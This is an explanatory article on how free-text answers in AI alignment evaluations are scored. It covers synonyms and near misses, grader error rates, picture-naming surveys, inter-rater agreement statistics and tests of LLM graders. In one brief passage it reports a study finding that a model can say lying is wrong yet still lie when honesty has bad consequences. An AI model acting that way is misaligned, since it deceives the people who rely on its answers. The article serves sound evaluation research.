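# Scoring Free-Form Answers in Alignment Evaluations: Synonyms, Paraphrase and Partial Credit

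## Why one concept can produce many correct answers

An alignment evaluation tests how an AI system is inclined to behave, and in particular whether it tends to act as people intend. A dangerous-capability evaluation, in the terms of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), tests for abilities such as designing a biological weapon, whereas an alignment evaluation tests for a propensity to use abilities for harm, for instance in pursuit of goals that users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that "conflict with human intentions, values, or norms".

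Many alignment evaluations observe what a model does in a staged situation. Others test whether a model can show in its own words that it has a concept. *MoReBench* (2025) has models reason through moral dilemmas and scores the reasoning against a rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote for each case. In concept injection experiments, such as those in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers add a pattern that stands for a concept to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and see whether the model can name the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 terms from literature, game theory and psychology.

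A multiple-choice test would show the model the word that the test is meant to draw out. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model trained on the options alone can often pick the right one without seeing the question. Free-text answers avoid both problems, but a person or an automated grader must then decide which answers count as correct.

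People cannot read all of these answers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) predicted that comprehensive alignment evaluations would be the hardest kind to build, since they have to give assurance about behaviour across a wide range of settings. Covering many settings takes many questions, so the answers are often scored by a program that compares strings of letters, or by an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, uses an LLM grader to judge whether a model has named the injected concept.

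### Scoring as a question of membership

In Chandak and colleagues' formulation, Q is a question, R is a model's response, and A_Q is the set of all correct answers to Q. Scoring the response means deciding whether R belongs to A_Q. This set is the *accepted set*, which contains every answer that ought to count as correct, whether or not anyone has listed it. The *reference answer* is the single answer or list of answers that the test's makers wrote down as correct.

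If a question has one correct answer that can be written in only one way, the accepted set contains only the reference answer, and a string comparison is enough to score a response. Mathematical answers are nearly as easy to score, because although one half can be written in endlessly many ways, fixed rules can show that 0.5 and 3/6 are the same number. Ordinary language has no such rules, and the number of ways to say one thing grows very quickly with length. A sentence with ten places where any of four wordings would do has 4¹⁰ versions, a little over a million.

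In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) measured this growth for translation, where the source sentence fixes the meaning and only the wording can vary. Annotators built networks of correct English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words each. An annotator typed the alternatives for each phrase once ("prime minister", "premier", "head of government"), and the software combined them into whole sentences. A single annotator's network contained a median of 1.5 million translations for an Arabic sentence and 5.2 million for a Chinese one. Pooling the annotators' networks raised both medians above 20 billion.

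Dreyer and Marcu found that even these networks lacked many translations that other people had produced independently. On average, turning an independent translation into the nearest one in the network took edits amounting to 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as adding or dropping an optional "the" or "of", replacing "this" with "that", or changing a spelling. So even with a list of billions of entries, a grader who insisted on an exact match could reject a competent translator's ordinary sentence.

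The name of a value is only a few words long, so listing its correct versions wouldn't take billions of entries, but even short answers vary. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lionel Messi, who may also appear as "Leo Messi", "Messi" or "Lionel Andrés Messi". The names of values vary more, because values have no official names. For *VAL-Bench* (2025), language models read 22,950 prompts on contested issues and wrote down the values involved, which produced more than 34,000 different entries. The researchers then grouped these by similarity of meaning into 1,000. They used K-means clustering, which takes the number of groups as a setting, so the 1,000 is not an estimate of how many values there are. But the raw list includes entries like "tradition prioritization" and "labor devaluation", which few test makers would have thought to write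 down in advance.

A longer list of accepted answers only partly solves the problem, because it can also be unclear whether an answer belongs on the list. Chandak and colleagues assume that every response is definitely correct or incorrect, so the set of correct answers is well defined. That assumption is reasonable for most exam questions, but much less so for questions about which value matters in a particular case.

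### A running example

Some studies really do ask for values in this way. The prompt in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) presents an everyday dilemma with two options and asks a model for the single most dominant core value behind each, in one to four words. The example here is invented, but follows the same pattern. A man is selling his car. He knows that the engine is failing, and the buyer has not asked about it. The test question is "Which value is at stake in this case?", and the reference answer is "honesty". Five models respond:

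| Response (invented) | Relation to "honesty" | Does it belong in the accepted set? |
|---|---|---|
| "truthfulness" | synonym | yes |
| "not misleading people" | paraphrase | yes |
| "integrity" | near miss | open to dispute |
| "loyalty" | wrong | no |
| "honesty or fairness" | hedge | depends on the rule for double answers |

A *near miss* is an answer that is broader or narrower than the right concept, or that names a related one. "Integrity" is broader than honesty, because a person of integrity tells the truth but also keeps promises and turns down bribes. Different test makers might accept it, reject it or give it *partial credit*, a score between wrong and right. A hedged answer, which names more than one value, raises a different difficulty. If it earns full marks, a model can raise its score by naming several values every time. If it earns nothing, a model that gave the right value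 and added a second, defensible one gets the same score as a model that wrongly answered "loyalty".

Simple automatic rules score these five responses badly. An exact comparison with "honesty" rejects all of them. Wang and colleagues used a looser rule for chatbots' long answers, counting an answer as correct if a reference answer appeared anywhere in it. In the car seller example, that rule accepts only the hedge, which doesn't choose an answer, and rejects the synonym and the paraphrase.

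### Strict and lenient errors

A grader can go wrong in two directions. A *strict error* is marking a correct answer wrong, as when the exact comparison rejects "truthfulness". A *lenient error* is marking a wrong answer correct, which would happen if an LLM grader let "loyalty" through because it is also a virtue. Two rates describe how prone a grader is to each. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader marks correct, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate them with a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Suppose that such a grader scores 100 responses to the question about the car, and that 60 of them are in fact correct:

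| Invented counts | Grader marks correct | Grader marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted set | 54 | 6 (strict errors) | 60 |
| Outside the accepted set | 12 (lenient errors) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 54/60, or 90%, and specificity is 28/40, or 70%. The evaluation would report a score of 66%, but the true score is 60%. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the score is off by only 6 percentage points even though 18 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

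The balance of errors differs between graders. If 25 of the 60 correct responses consist of the bare word "honesty", an exact comparison has perfect specificity but a sensitivity of only 42%, and it gives a score of 25%. Lee and colleagues consider the opposite case, a grader that marks everything correct. It has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and gives every model a score of 100%.

To learn a grader's two rates, researchers need a *calibration sample*, a set of answers that both people and the grader have scored, with the human verdicts treated as the truth. Lee and colleagues state that this requires either that the people agree or that a procedure fixed in advance settles their disagreements. The way that procedure treats near misses can change both rates considerably. Suppose that 10 of the 12 lenient errors in the table were the response "integrity", and that the test makers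 now decide to accept it. The accepted set then covers 70 of the 100 responses, sensitivity rises to 64/70 (91%) and specificity to 28/30 (93%). The score of 66%, which had been too high, is now too low, although the grader's verdicts are the same. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe a grader together with a decision about which answers to accept, and a published rate means little without that decision.

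### Having a concept and producing the expected word

Even an error-free grader would leave a gap between the score and what an alignment evaluation is meant to measure. To earn a mark, a model must have the concept and express it in a word that someone expected, and the grader must recognise that word. A single score doesn't show which of these steps failed. A model that fails the question about the car may have missed the point of the case, or it may have seen the point and written "candour" when the grader accepted only "honesty".

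A model can encode the right answer and still not produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inside-Out* for simple facts, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. They put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models, sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and had an LLM grader mark the answers right or wrong. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a given answer was correct. They defined knowledge as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. By this measure, the classifier's rankings showed 40% more knowledge on average than rankings based on the models' output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

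A test that scores only the output would count those cases as ignorance. It is uncertain how far the result applies to concepts like honesty, since each question had one unambiguous answer and ranking an answer highly is only a weak form of "knowing" it. The finding also depends partly on the grader. If the grader had wrongly rejected some correct paraphrases among the 1,000 answers, the model would seem never to have produced an answer that it did produce. Gekhman and colleagues chose an LLM grader because string matching misjudges paraphrases and answers at a different level of detail, and they checked its judgments against human ones.

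A model can also fail in the opposite way, by producing the right words without understanding the concept. In the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but when a model that had defined a term correctly was asked to produce an example, it failed in 40% of cases. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good question is one that nobody with a typical misunderstanding would get right. A person who can define a haiku can therefore be trusted to recognise one. The same inference holds for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well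 fail less often, but showing this would require testing whether they can use concepts as well as define them.

Alignment also depends on whether a model acts on the concepts it has. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) points out that a model can correctly answer that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has bad consequences. No rule for scoring open answers can show whether a model will act on what it says, but a good rule can keep evaluators from mistaking grading errors for facts about the model.

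Different kinds of study address different links in this chain. Surveys in which many people name the same thing show how widely correct names vary, and so how many a short reference list will miss. Studies of agreement between human raters show how unclear the boundary of the accepted set is, and experiments on rubrics and partial credit show how far a written rule can clarify it. Comparisons of automatic graders with human verdicts give the graders' sensitivity and specificity, at least for the kinds of answer sampled. Experiments that change the wording but not the meaning can separate a grader's response to words from its response to content. Statistical theory can be used to calculate how given error rates affect a score, or the difference between two models. Some studies re-examine the scoring of an alignment evaluation, as *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) does for MoReBench,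 and these can show whether a conclusion about a model depended on the grading rule.

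## Surveys of how people name the same thing

Psychologists who study memory, vision or language often use pictures of everyday objects, and they need to know in advance what people will call each one. They therefore ask a few dozen people to name the same pictures and publish the results as *picture-naming norms*. The main measure in these norms is *name agreement*, usually the percentage of people who give the most common name. Because everyone sees the same pictures, the norms show fairly directly how much people's words for the same thing vary.

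In 1980, the psychologists Snodgrass and Vanderwart published the best-known norms, which give names for 260 line drawings. Many later surveys use colour photographs. For *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English* (2024), van Hoef, Lynott and Connell recruited 60 British native English speakers online. Each person saw one photograph at a time, pressed the space bar when a name came to mind, and then typed that name, or "DK" for "don't know". The median photograph received 32 usable answers.

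The researchers then cleaned the answers, for example by counting "chiwawa" and "chiuaua" as "chihuahua". They kept names that were clearly wrong, because nobody had yet established which names people use for these photographs. They reasoned that if several people took a computer mouse for a helmet, the picture might look like one. On average, 66% of people gave a photograph's most common name. This share ranged from 16% to 100%, and the median photograph received five different names.

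Agreement is higher for line drawings, at about 85% in the two English sets that van Hoef and colleagues use for comparison, possibly because photographs show more detail, which can prompt more specific names. But the choice of objects also matters. For *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement* (2026), Lefebvre, Turcotte and colleagues chose 237 photographs to match the classic line drawings as closely as possible, and agreement among their French-speaking respondents was about 84%.

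### Measuring the spread of names

Name agreement depends only on the commonest name. If half of the respondents say "couch", it is 50% whether the other half all say "sofa" or each say something different. Most norms therefore also report the *H statistic*, which measures in bits how widely the names are spread:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who give the i-th name, and the sum runs over all the different names. If everyone gives the same name, H is 0. Two equally common names give an H of 1, and four give an H of 2. Suppose that 100 people name a picture of a sofa:

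| Name (invented shares) | p | p log₂(1/p) | p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| sofa | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| settee | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| love seat | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.69 (before rounding) | 0.36 |

H is about 1.69. If the 50 people who didn't say "couch" had all said "sofa", H would have been 1, and name agreement would still have been 50%. The average H is 1.38 for the 800 English photographs and 0.67 for one of the English sets of line drawings.

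The last column gives the chance that two people picked at random use the same name. The chance that both say "couch" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the chance that both say "sofa" is 0.09, and the total over all names is 0.36. A test maker who has run the survey will choose "couch" as a one-word answer key, and because name agreement is 50%, the key will fail half of the respondents. A test maker who writes down the first word that comes to mind may well write "settee". Keys written this way will match a respondent 36% of the time on average.

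H measures how much the names vary, whether or not they are correct. A love seat is a sofa for two, so "love seat" is an error if the picture shows a longer sofa. Without those ten answers, H falls to 1.35. Counting the respondents a one-word key would wrongly reject requires looking at the names themselves.

### Why people give different names

Vitkovitch and Tyrrell's *Sources of Disagreement in Object Naming* (1995), which Lefebvre and colleagues summarise, examined how British speakers name objects. Some people shorten or lengthen a name, as with "television", "TV" and "TV set", where the most common name reached 64%. Some objects have several correct names, such as "sofa", "settee" and "couch" (69%). Some people also name something else in the same category, such as by calling an ant a "spider" or an "insect" (76%).

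These percentages are similar, but only wrong names suggest that people failed to identify the object. Naming times support this distinction. O'Sullivan, Lepage and colleagues (2012) report in *North-American Norms for Name Disagreement* that Vitkovitch and Tyrrell found that both kinds of disagreement slow people down. The delay comes at or before the stage of recognising the object's structure when people give wrong names, and later, when they retrieve the word, if they give different correct names.

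O'Sullivan and colleagues then sorted all the less common names in two sets of pictures, the classic line drawings and 467 photographs from a large photo bank. Among the less common names for the photographs, 57% were correct, 32% were wrong and 11% were hard to judge, often because people had made up their own phrases, such as "hold presser". For the drawings, 68% were correct, 30% were wrong and 2% were hard to judge.

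The most common name for each photograph made up 65% of the answers on average. If 57% of the other 35% were also correct, an answer key with only the most common name would have wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages are averages over pictures that had different numbers of alternative names.

Most of the correct alternatives were not synonyms. Of the less common names for the photographs, 26% were more specific than the most common name, 21% were less specific, and only 7% were synonyms. For one photograph of a chair, 51% of people answered "chair", and everyone else used the word in a phrase such as "desk chair", "swivel chair" or "computer chair". Counting only the main noun would raise agreement on this picture from 51% to 100%, and it raised the average for all the photographs from 65% to 77%.

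Synonyms were more common in a Dutch survey of about 1,400 photographs, *Bank of Standardized Stimuli (BOSS)* (2021), by Decuyper, Brysbaert and colleagues. They looked at 204 cases in which a photograph had two popular names. In 46% of these, one name was broader than the other, as with "guitar" and "electric guitar", and in 31% the names were synonyms in a loose sense. In both surveys, an answer key that added only synonyms would still have missed many correct names.

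Names also vary by region. Lefebvre and colleagues showed their 237 photographs to 105 French speakers in Quebec and 106 in France. The two groups had nearly the same overall scores, with name agreement of 84% and 83% and an average H of 0.67 and 0.73. But the most common name differed for 33 of the photographs (14%). People in France mostly wrote "moufle" for a mitten and "pastèque" for a watermelon, while people in Quebec wrote "mitaine" and "melon d'eau".

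Some of the 33 differences may have other causes. One tool was most often a "file" in France and a "wood chisel" in Quebec, which suggests the photograph was unclear. Chance also plays a part. When Decuyper and colleagues split their Dutch respondents into two halves, the most common name differed between the halves for 8% of photographs, though with only about 25 people per photograph in each half. Still, pairs like "moufle" and "mitaine" are clearly regional, and a grader using one country's key would mark many correct answers from the other as wrong.

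### The judgements behind the numbers

Before counting names, researchers must decide which answers count as the same name, and teams use different rules. Decuyper and colleagues merged singulars with plurals and ordinary forms with diminutives. They ignored colours, so "blue cup" counted as "cup", but they treated "plastic cup" as a separate name. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, researchers working on the original English norms for the same photo bank ignored an adjective only if it had no bearing on what the object was, as in "empty glass". They ignored only seven adjectives in 20,760 responses.

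Such rules may explain some of the differences between published figures. The average H was 1.03 in an earlier survey of Quebec French speakers and 0.67 in the 2026 one. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that data processing and their larger number of respondents may partly explain the difference. The two surveys also used different selections of photographs.

Deciding which names are errors is harder. For *Naming in a multilingual context* (2024), Shenoy, Nickels and Krishnan asked 30 speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India, to name pictures of objects. Some called an accordion a "harmonium". The harmonium also has bellows and a keyboard and is much more familiar in India, so a person could recognize the kind of object pictured and still choose this word. The researchers counted it as an error because the harmonium is a different instrument. They noted that earlier work gives no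 clear guidance on whether H should include incorrect names, so they calculated it both ways. The average H for 663 pictures was 0.89 with all names and 0.72 with only the correct ones.

They also reported that, on average, 91% of answers referred to the right object under some name, but only 71% used the most common correct name. An answer key that accepted only that name would have wrongly rejected about 19% of all answers, close to the roughly 20% for the North American photographs.

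Researchers also disagree about whether to accept broader names. According to Lefebvre and colleagues, Vitkovitch and Tyrrell treated "insect" for an ant as an error. O'Sullivan and colleagues counted "fruit" for a blackberry as correct. In *Psycholinguistic norms for the dominant and secondary names*, a survey of Mandarin speakers, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) accepted broader names and names for a part of the object. They rejected ordinary English words such as "pen", whereas the Kannada survey accepted "camel" from people who could have used the Kannada word.

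None of these rules is obviously right or wrong, and different purposes could justify different rules. A respondent who answers "insect" has recognised roughly what was in the picture, which may be enough for a study of vision but would not be enough for a test of whether someone can tell ants from beetles. Whether "integrity" should count in the car seller example also depends on the test's purpose.

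### The vocabulary problem

In the 1980s, researchers at Bell Laboratories encountered the same variation in the design of computer systems. A user who wanted to remove a file had to type the exact command the designer had chosen, and might try "remove", "erase" or "kill" when the system recognised only "delete". *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words that people choose spontaneously in five domains. In every domain, the chance that two people would favour the same term was below 0.20. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18. Furnas and colleagues concluded that if a system accepted only one word, chosen by its designer, users would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

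*Statistical Semantics* (1983), an earlier article by the same team in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*, describes four sets of data in detail. In one study, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for correcting a marked-up text, and the researchers picked out the main verbs. Other participants described common objects, put items for sale into categories, or chose index words for recipes. The table shows how often a user's word would match one stored in a system that had one or more words for each item. Where there are two figures, they are low and high estimates.

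| What people named | One other person's word | Best single word | Best three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 basic editing operations | 7% | 15–16% | 37–38% |
| The same operations, split into 25 types | 11% | 19–22% | 42–49% |
| 50 common objects | 12% | 26–28% | 42–48% |
| 64 items for sale | 14% | 26–34% | 45–59% |
| 188 recipes | 18% | 31–36% | 58–67% |

The first column is the sum of squared shares, averaged over the items, like the 0.36 in the sofa example. The second column, the most common word's share, can't be larger than the square root of the first, because the sum includes the square of that share. If two people agree 18% of the time, no single word can cover more than about 42% of answers. A test maker can therefore estimate the best possible result for a one-word key by counting how often pairs of people match, without recording which words they used.

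People agreed much less on these tasks than in picture naming, partly because the tasks were different. In the study of common objects, people had to describe an item without using its name, and the researchers counted the first content word of each description. The recipes had no short standard names. Naming the value at stake in a test case may be more like these tasks than like naming a chair, since several descriptions can fit the same case.

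When the same person described the same type of edit twice, they used the same main verb only 34% of the time. Cooking teachers who chose index words for other experts agreed with each other 11% of the time, while novices who chose them for other novices agreed 32% of the time. Each of these groups had only four people, so the difference may not mean much, but the data give no reason to think that an expert's word is a safer reference answer.

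Furnas and colleagues proposed a remedy called *unlimited aliasing*, in which the system stores every word that people use for an item instead of one official name. The blogger Durusau quotes the paper's introduction, where they report that rich lists of aliases can raise success rates three to five times.

Aliases can also introduce errors, however, because people use the same word for different things. Brennan also reports from the 1987 paper that even with 20 synonyms for a command, the chance of a match was only about 80%. In an application with 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. A computer system can show the user a short menu of possible meanings. A grader usually can't, so each alias that also fits a wrong answer can turn strict errors into lenient ones. For example, if "doing the right thing" is an alias for "honesty", a model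 can earn the mark without identifying honesty as the issue.

In conversation, people solve this problem by settling on shared terms. Brennan found that people in different conversations chose the same term for a common object only 10% of the time, but that partners who kept discussing an object came to use the same words. A model that answers a test question once and gets no reply cannot converge on the test maker's vocabulary this way.

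### Using naming surveys to write answer keys

The simplest use of a naming survey is to estimate the highest score people could get when the answer key accepts only one word. If 66% of people give the most common name, the key can credit at most 66% of them, so a score of 66% may reflect perfect recognition. This limit applies to an AI model only if the model varies its names as people do. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, might use the most common name more often than people do, or might prefer more specific names. Evaluators could check by showing the model the photographs from a naming survey many times and comparing how often the model and people use each name.

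Surveys can also supply entries for the alias lists that some automatic graders use. Published norms often list alternative names with their frequencies, and a person can then strike out the wrong ones. Such a list will never be complete, because the number of different words tends to keep growing as researchers collect more answers. In the Bell System Technical Journal study of common objects, people used each of more than 340 words only once. But the first few additions help a lot. In the sofa example, adding "sofa" to the key raises its coverage from 50% to 80%, and adding "settee" raises it to 90%.

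Low agreement can also be a sign of a bad test item. Decuyper and colleagues set aside 208 of their photographs, or 15%, because too many people did not recognise the object, the most common name was wrong, or fewer than 20% of people gave that name. Sometimes the picture causes the disagreement. In a Canadian survey, everyone who named a photograph of celery called it "celery", but only a little over a third of British respondents did so in the survey by van Hoef and colleagues. Others wrote "parsley", "leek" or "coriander". The Canadian photograph showed the stalks without leaves, while the British survey's photographs showed them upright with the leaves on. A description of a moral dilemma can be flawed in the same way if incidental details draw attention to a value that the author did not have in mind.

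But name agreement doesn't show that the people who gave the common word understood it. A respondent may have learned to say "accordion" without knowing how the instrument differs from a harmonium, and models too can produce correct words without having the concept. The most common name can also be wrong, as it was for some of the Dutch photographs.

Picture-naming norms also leave out most abstract concepts, such as honesty, because they cannot be photographed. O'Sullivan and colleagues judged each name against the pictured object's real identity, and could sometimes check it against the object's brand or material. The Bell System Technical Journal study did include some abstract words, but the researchers had chosen those words and asked people to describe them, so they knew what each description was meant to convey. By contrast, if 60 people in a survey about the man selling his car wrote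 "honesty" and 25 wrote "fairness", the counts would show which words people use, but not whether "fairness" was another name for the same value, a second value in the same case, or a mistake.

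## Studies of agreement between human raters

Evaluators usually judge automatic graders against human verdicts on which answers are correct, but those verdicts vary too. In *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions* (2023), Zhang, Heffernan and Lan studied scores from 0 to 4 that teachers had given to short answers. In one question, Chris has spent $9 of his $12, and Jessie correctly says that this is exactly 0.75 of the money. One teacher gave 0 to the answer "Jessie is wrong", and another gave full marks to "Jessie is incorrect".

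### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. Suppose that two people independently score 100 answers to the question about the car seller:

| Invented counts | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| A rejects | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

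They agree on 80 answers, but they would have agreed on many of them without reading any. If A accepted 65% of answers at random and B accepted 55%, both would accept about 36% and both would reject about 16%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula, in which P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.59

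Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if raters agree less often than chance would predict.

*Scott's pi* uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled acceptance rate, here 60%, which gives 0.58. The two coefficients differ more when one rater is much stricter than the other, because kappa takes each rater's own acceptance rate as given, whereas pi counts the gap between the rates as disagreement.

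*Weighted kappa* measures agreement on scores that have an order, such as wrong, partly right and right. It counts small disagreements less than large ones. With linear weights, a one-step disagreement on this three-point scale counts half as much as a two-step disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts a quarter as much.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the observed disagreement (D_o) with the disagreement expected by chance (D_e): α = 1 − D_o/D_e. It works with any number of raters, with categorical or numerical scores, and with missing scores, so it suits projects where each rater scores only some of the answers. For two raters with no missing scores, it is almost the same as Scott's pi.

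Among the maths answers, 523 had scores from more than one teacher, and kappa for these was only 0.083. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a reading comprehension test on which scorers reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88. However, the maths scores averaged about 3 out of 4, and kappa can be low when most scores are alike.

### When almost every answer passes

Suppose 93 of 100 answers meet a criterion and a careful rater marks exactly those as "met". A second rater writes "met" every time without reading. The two agree on 93% of answers. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.93 + 0 × 0.07, which is also 93%, so kappa is 0. This is fair because the second rater's verdicts contain no information about which answers meet the criterion.

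But kappa can be almost as low for raters who do read. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), domain experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of 0.067, because nearly all the labels were "correct". The paper therefore also reports an adjusted kappa that, for two labels, sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the raters do. By that formula, 92.6% agreement gives 0.85, but the rater who never reads would get 0.86.

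Neither coefficient shows whether the raters can recognise a failing answer. To check this more directly, evaluators can take the answers that at least one rater failed and count how many both failed. In the invented example, the count is zero out of seven. Evaluators can also add more answers that are likely to fail, but this changes the base rate, so kappa is no longer comparable with its value for the original sample.

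The problem is common in safety evaluations, where one label often dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason. Percent agreement alone can be misleadingly high. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), for example, 85% agreement on a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

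### Severity, halo and drift

A single coefficient doesn't show why raters differ. Research on exam marking distinguishes several patterns. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters do for the same work. In the car seller example, a severe rater might reject every near miss. *Halo* occurs when a rater's general impression of an answer or its author affects the scores for separate criteria. *Drift* is a change in a rater's severity or consistency over time.

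Borchers, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Learning from Judgment*, tried to predict the grades that 99 teachers had given to 30,585 written maths answers. They measured the chance that a model ranks a high-graded answer above a low-graded one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model using only the teacher's past grades scored 0.799, one using only the text of the answer scored 0.626, and one using both scored 0.815.

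Differences in severity could explain much of this, but the teachers graded different students, so a high average may also reflect a strong class. The model's numerical summary of the text may also have missed things the teachers noticed. Borchers and colleagues also saw signs of a halo effect, with remarks like "I don't know I just kinda did it" sometimes earning credit when the student had a strong record.

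Severity is easier to separate from quality when several raters score the same answers. The *many-facet Rasch model* then estimates both together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this form for ratings of summaries:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_c is the difficulty of the step from score c to the next one. Suppose that there are only two possible scores, that θ is 1, and that δ and τ_c are 0. A rater with severity 0 then has a 73% probability of giving the higher score, and a rater with severity 2 has a 27% probability. To look for halo, researchers check whether a rater's remaining deviations from the model are correlated across criteria.

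The simplest rater models assume that raters are equally consistent and never change. Zhang and colleagues gave each teacher a consistency parameter and a bias towards each score, and let both depend on the question and answer. This raised the kappa between predicted and actual scores from 0.617 to 0.641. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also lets severity and consistency change over the sequence of answers, so it can estimate drift.

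Researchers now apply these methods to LLM graders. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift in scores doesn't change the correlation. On 1,400 English essays, the average scores of 11 graders spanned 15 to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

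Replacing an LLM grader with a newer version can have the same effect as drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Averaging repeated scores from one grader made the result more stable but did not remove the grader's bias. Adjusting for severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced the graders' typical error only from 191 to 160 points, so most of the error came from disagreements about particular essays.

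One comparison suggested that the LLM graders showed more halo than trained people, but a second, which used the same essays and criteria for both groups, found no sign of this. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo. These graders are no longer the newest models, and the effects may differ in size for yes-or-no verdicts on short answers.

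### Can a language model replace a human rater?

Since people disagree with each other, an LLM grader that sometimes disagrees with them may still be an acceptable substitute. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide. Their test needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 answers that they have all scored. For categorical scores, it works as follows:

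1. Leave out one rater. For each answer, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the LLM grader and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Count how often the grader does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human scoring costs more. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. Then test whether the grader's figure is significantly higher than the result.
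4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that the grader does at least as well as a skilled rater on 88 of 100 answers, and the rater does at least as well as the grader on 90. The grader is slightly worse, but it still wins the comparison because 0.88 is significantly higher than 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A grader that passes the test is therefore good enough given its lower cost, but may be a little worse than a person.

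Many projects have no group of people who all score the same answers. For these, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that repeatedly draws three or more human scores per item, replaces one with the LLM's score, and compares agreement before and after. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%. Language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Whether they passed depended mainly on the dataset.

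In *BenGER* (May 2026), Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues applied the original test to exam-style answers in German law. Three reviewers from a pool of five blindly graded each of the 45 answers. On human-written answers, two of the six LLM graders, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed by winning against three of the five reviewers. Two others won against two reviewers, and the remaining two won against at most one. All six did worse on answers written by language models, where GPT-5.4-mini, the study's main grader, won against none.

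These results are very uncertain. Each reviewer scored only 7 to 21 of the answers, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differing by 24 points out of 100 on average. With so little data, a grader can fail because the test cannot detect a win, so the zero doesn't prove that GPT-5.4-mini graded worse than the reviewers. Still, alignment evaluations mostly score answers from language models, so passing on human-written answers is not enough to justify using a grader in them.

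### Reliability and validity

All of these methods compare verdicts with other verdicts, so they measure *reliability*, which is how consistently raters apply a rule. James stresses that high agreement does not establish *validity*, which is whether the rule fits the concept being tested.

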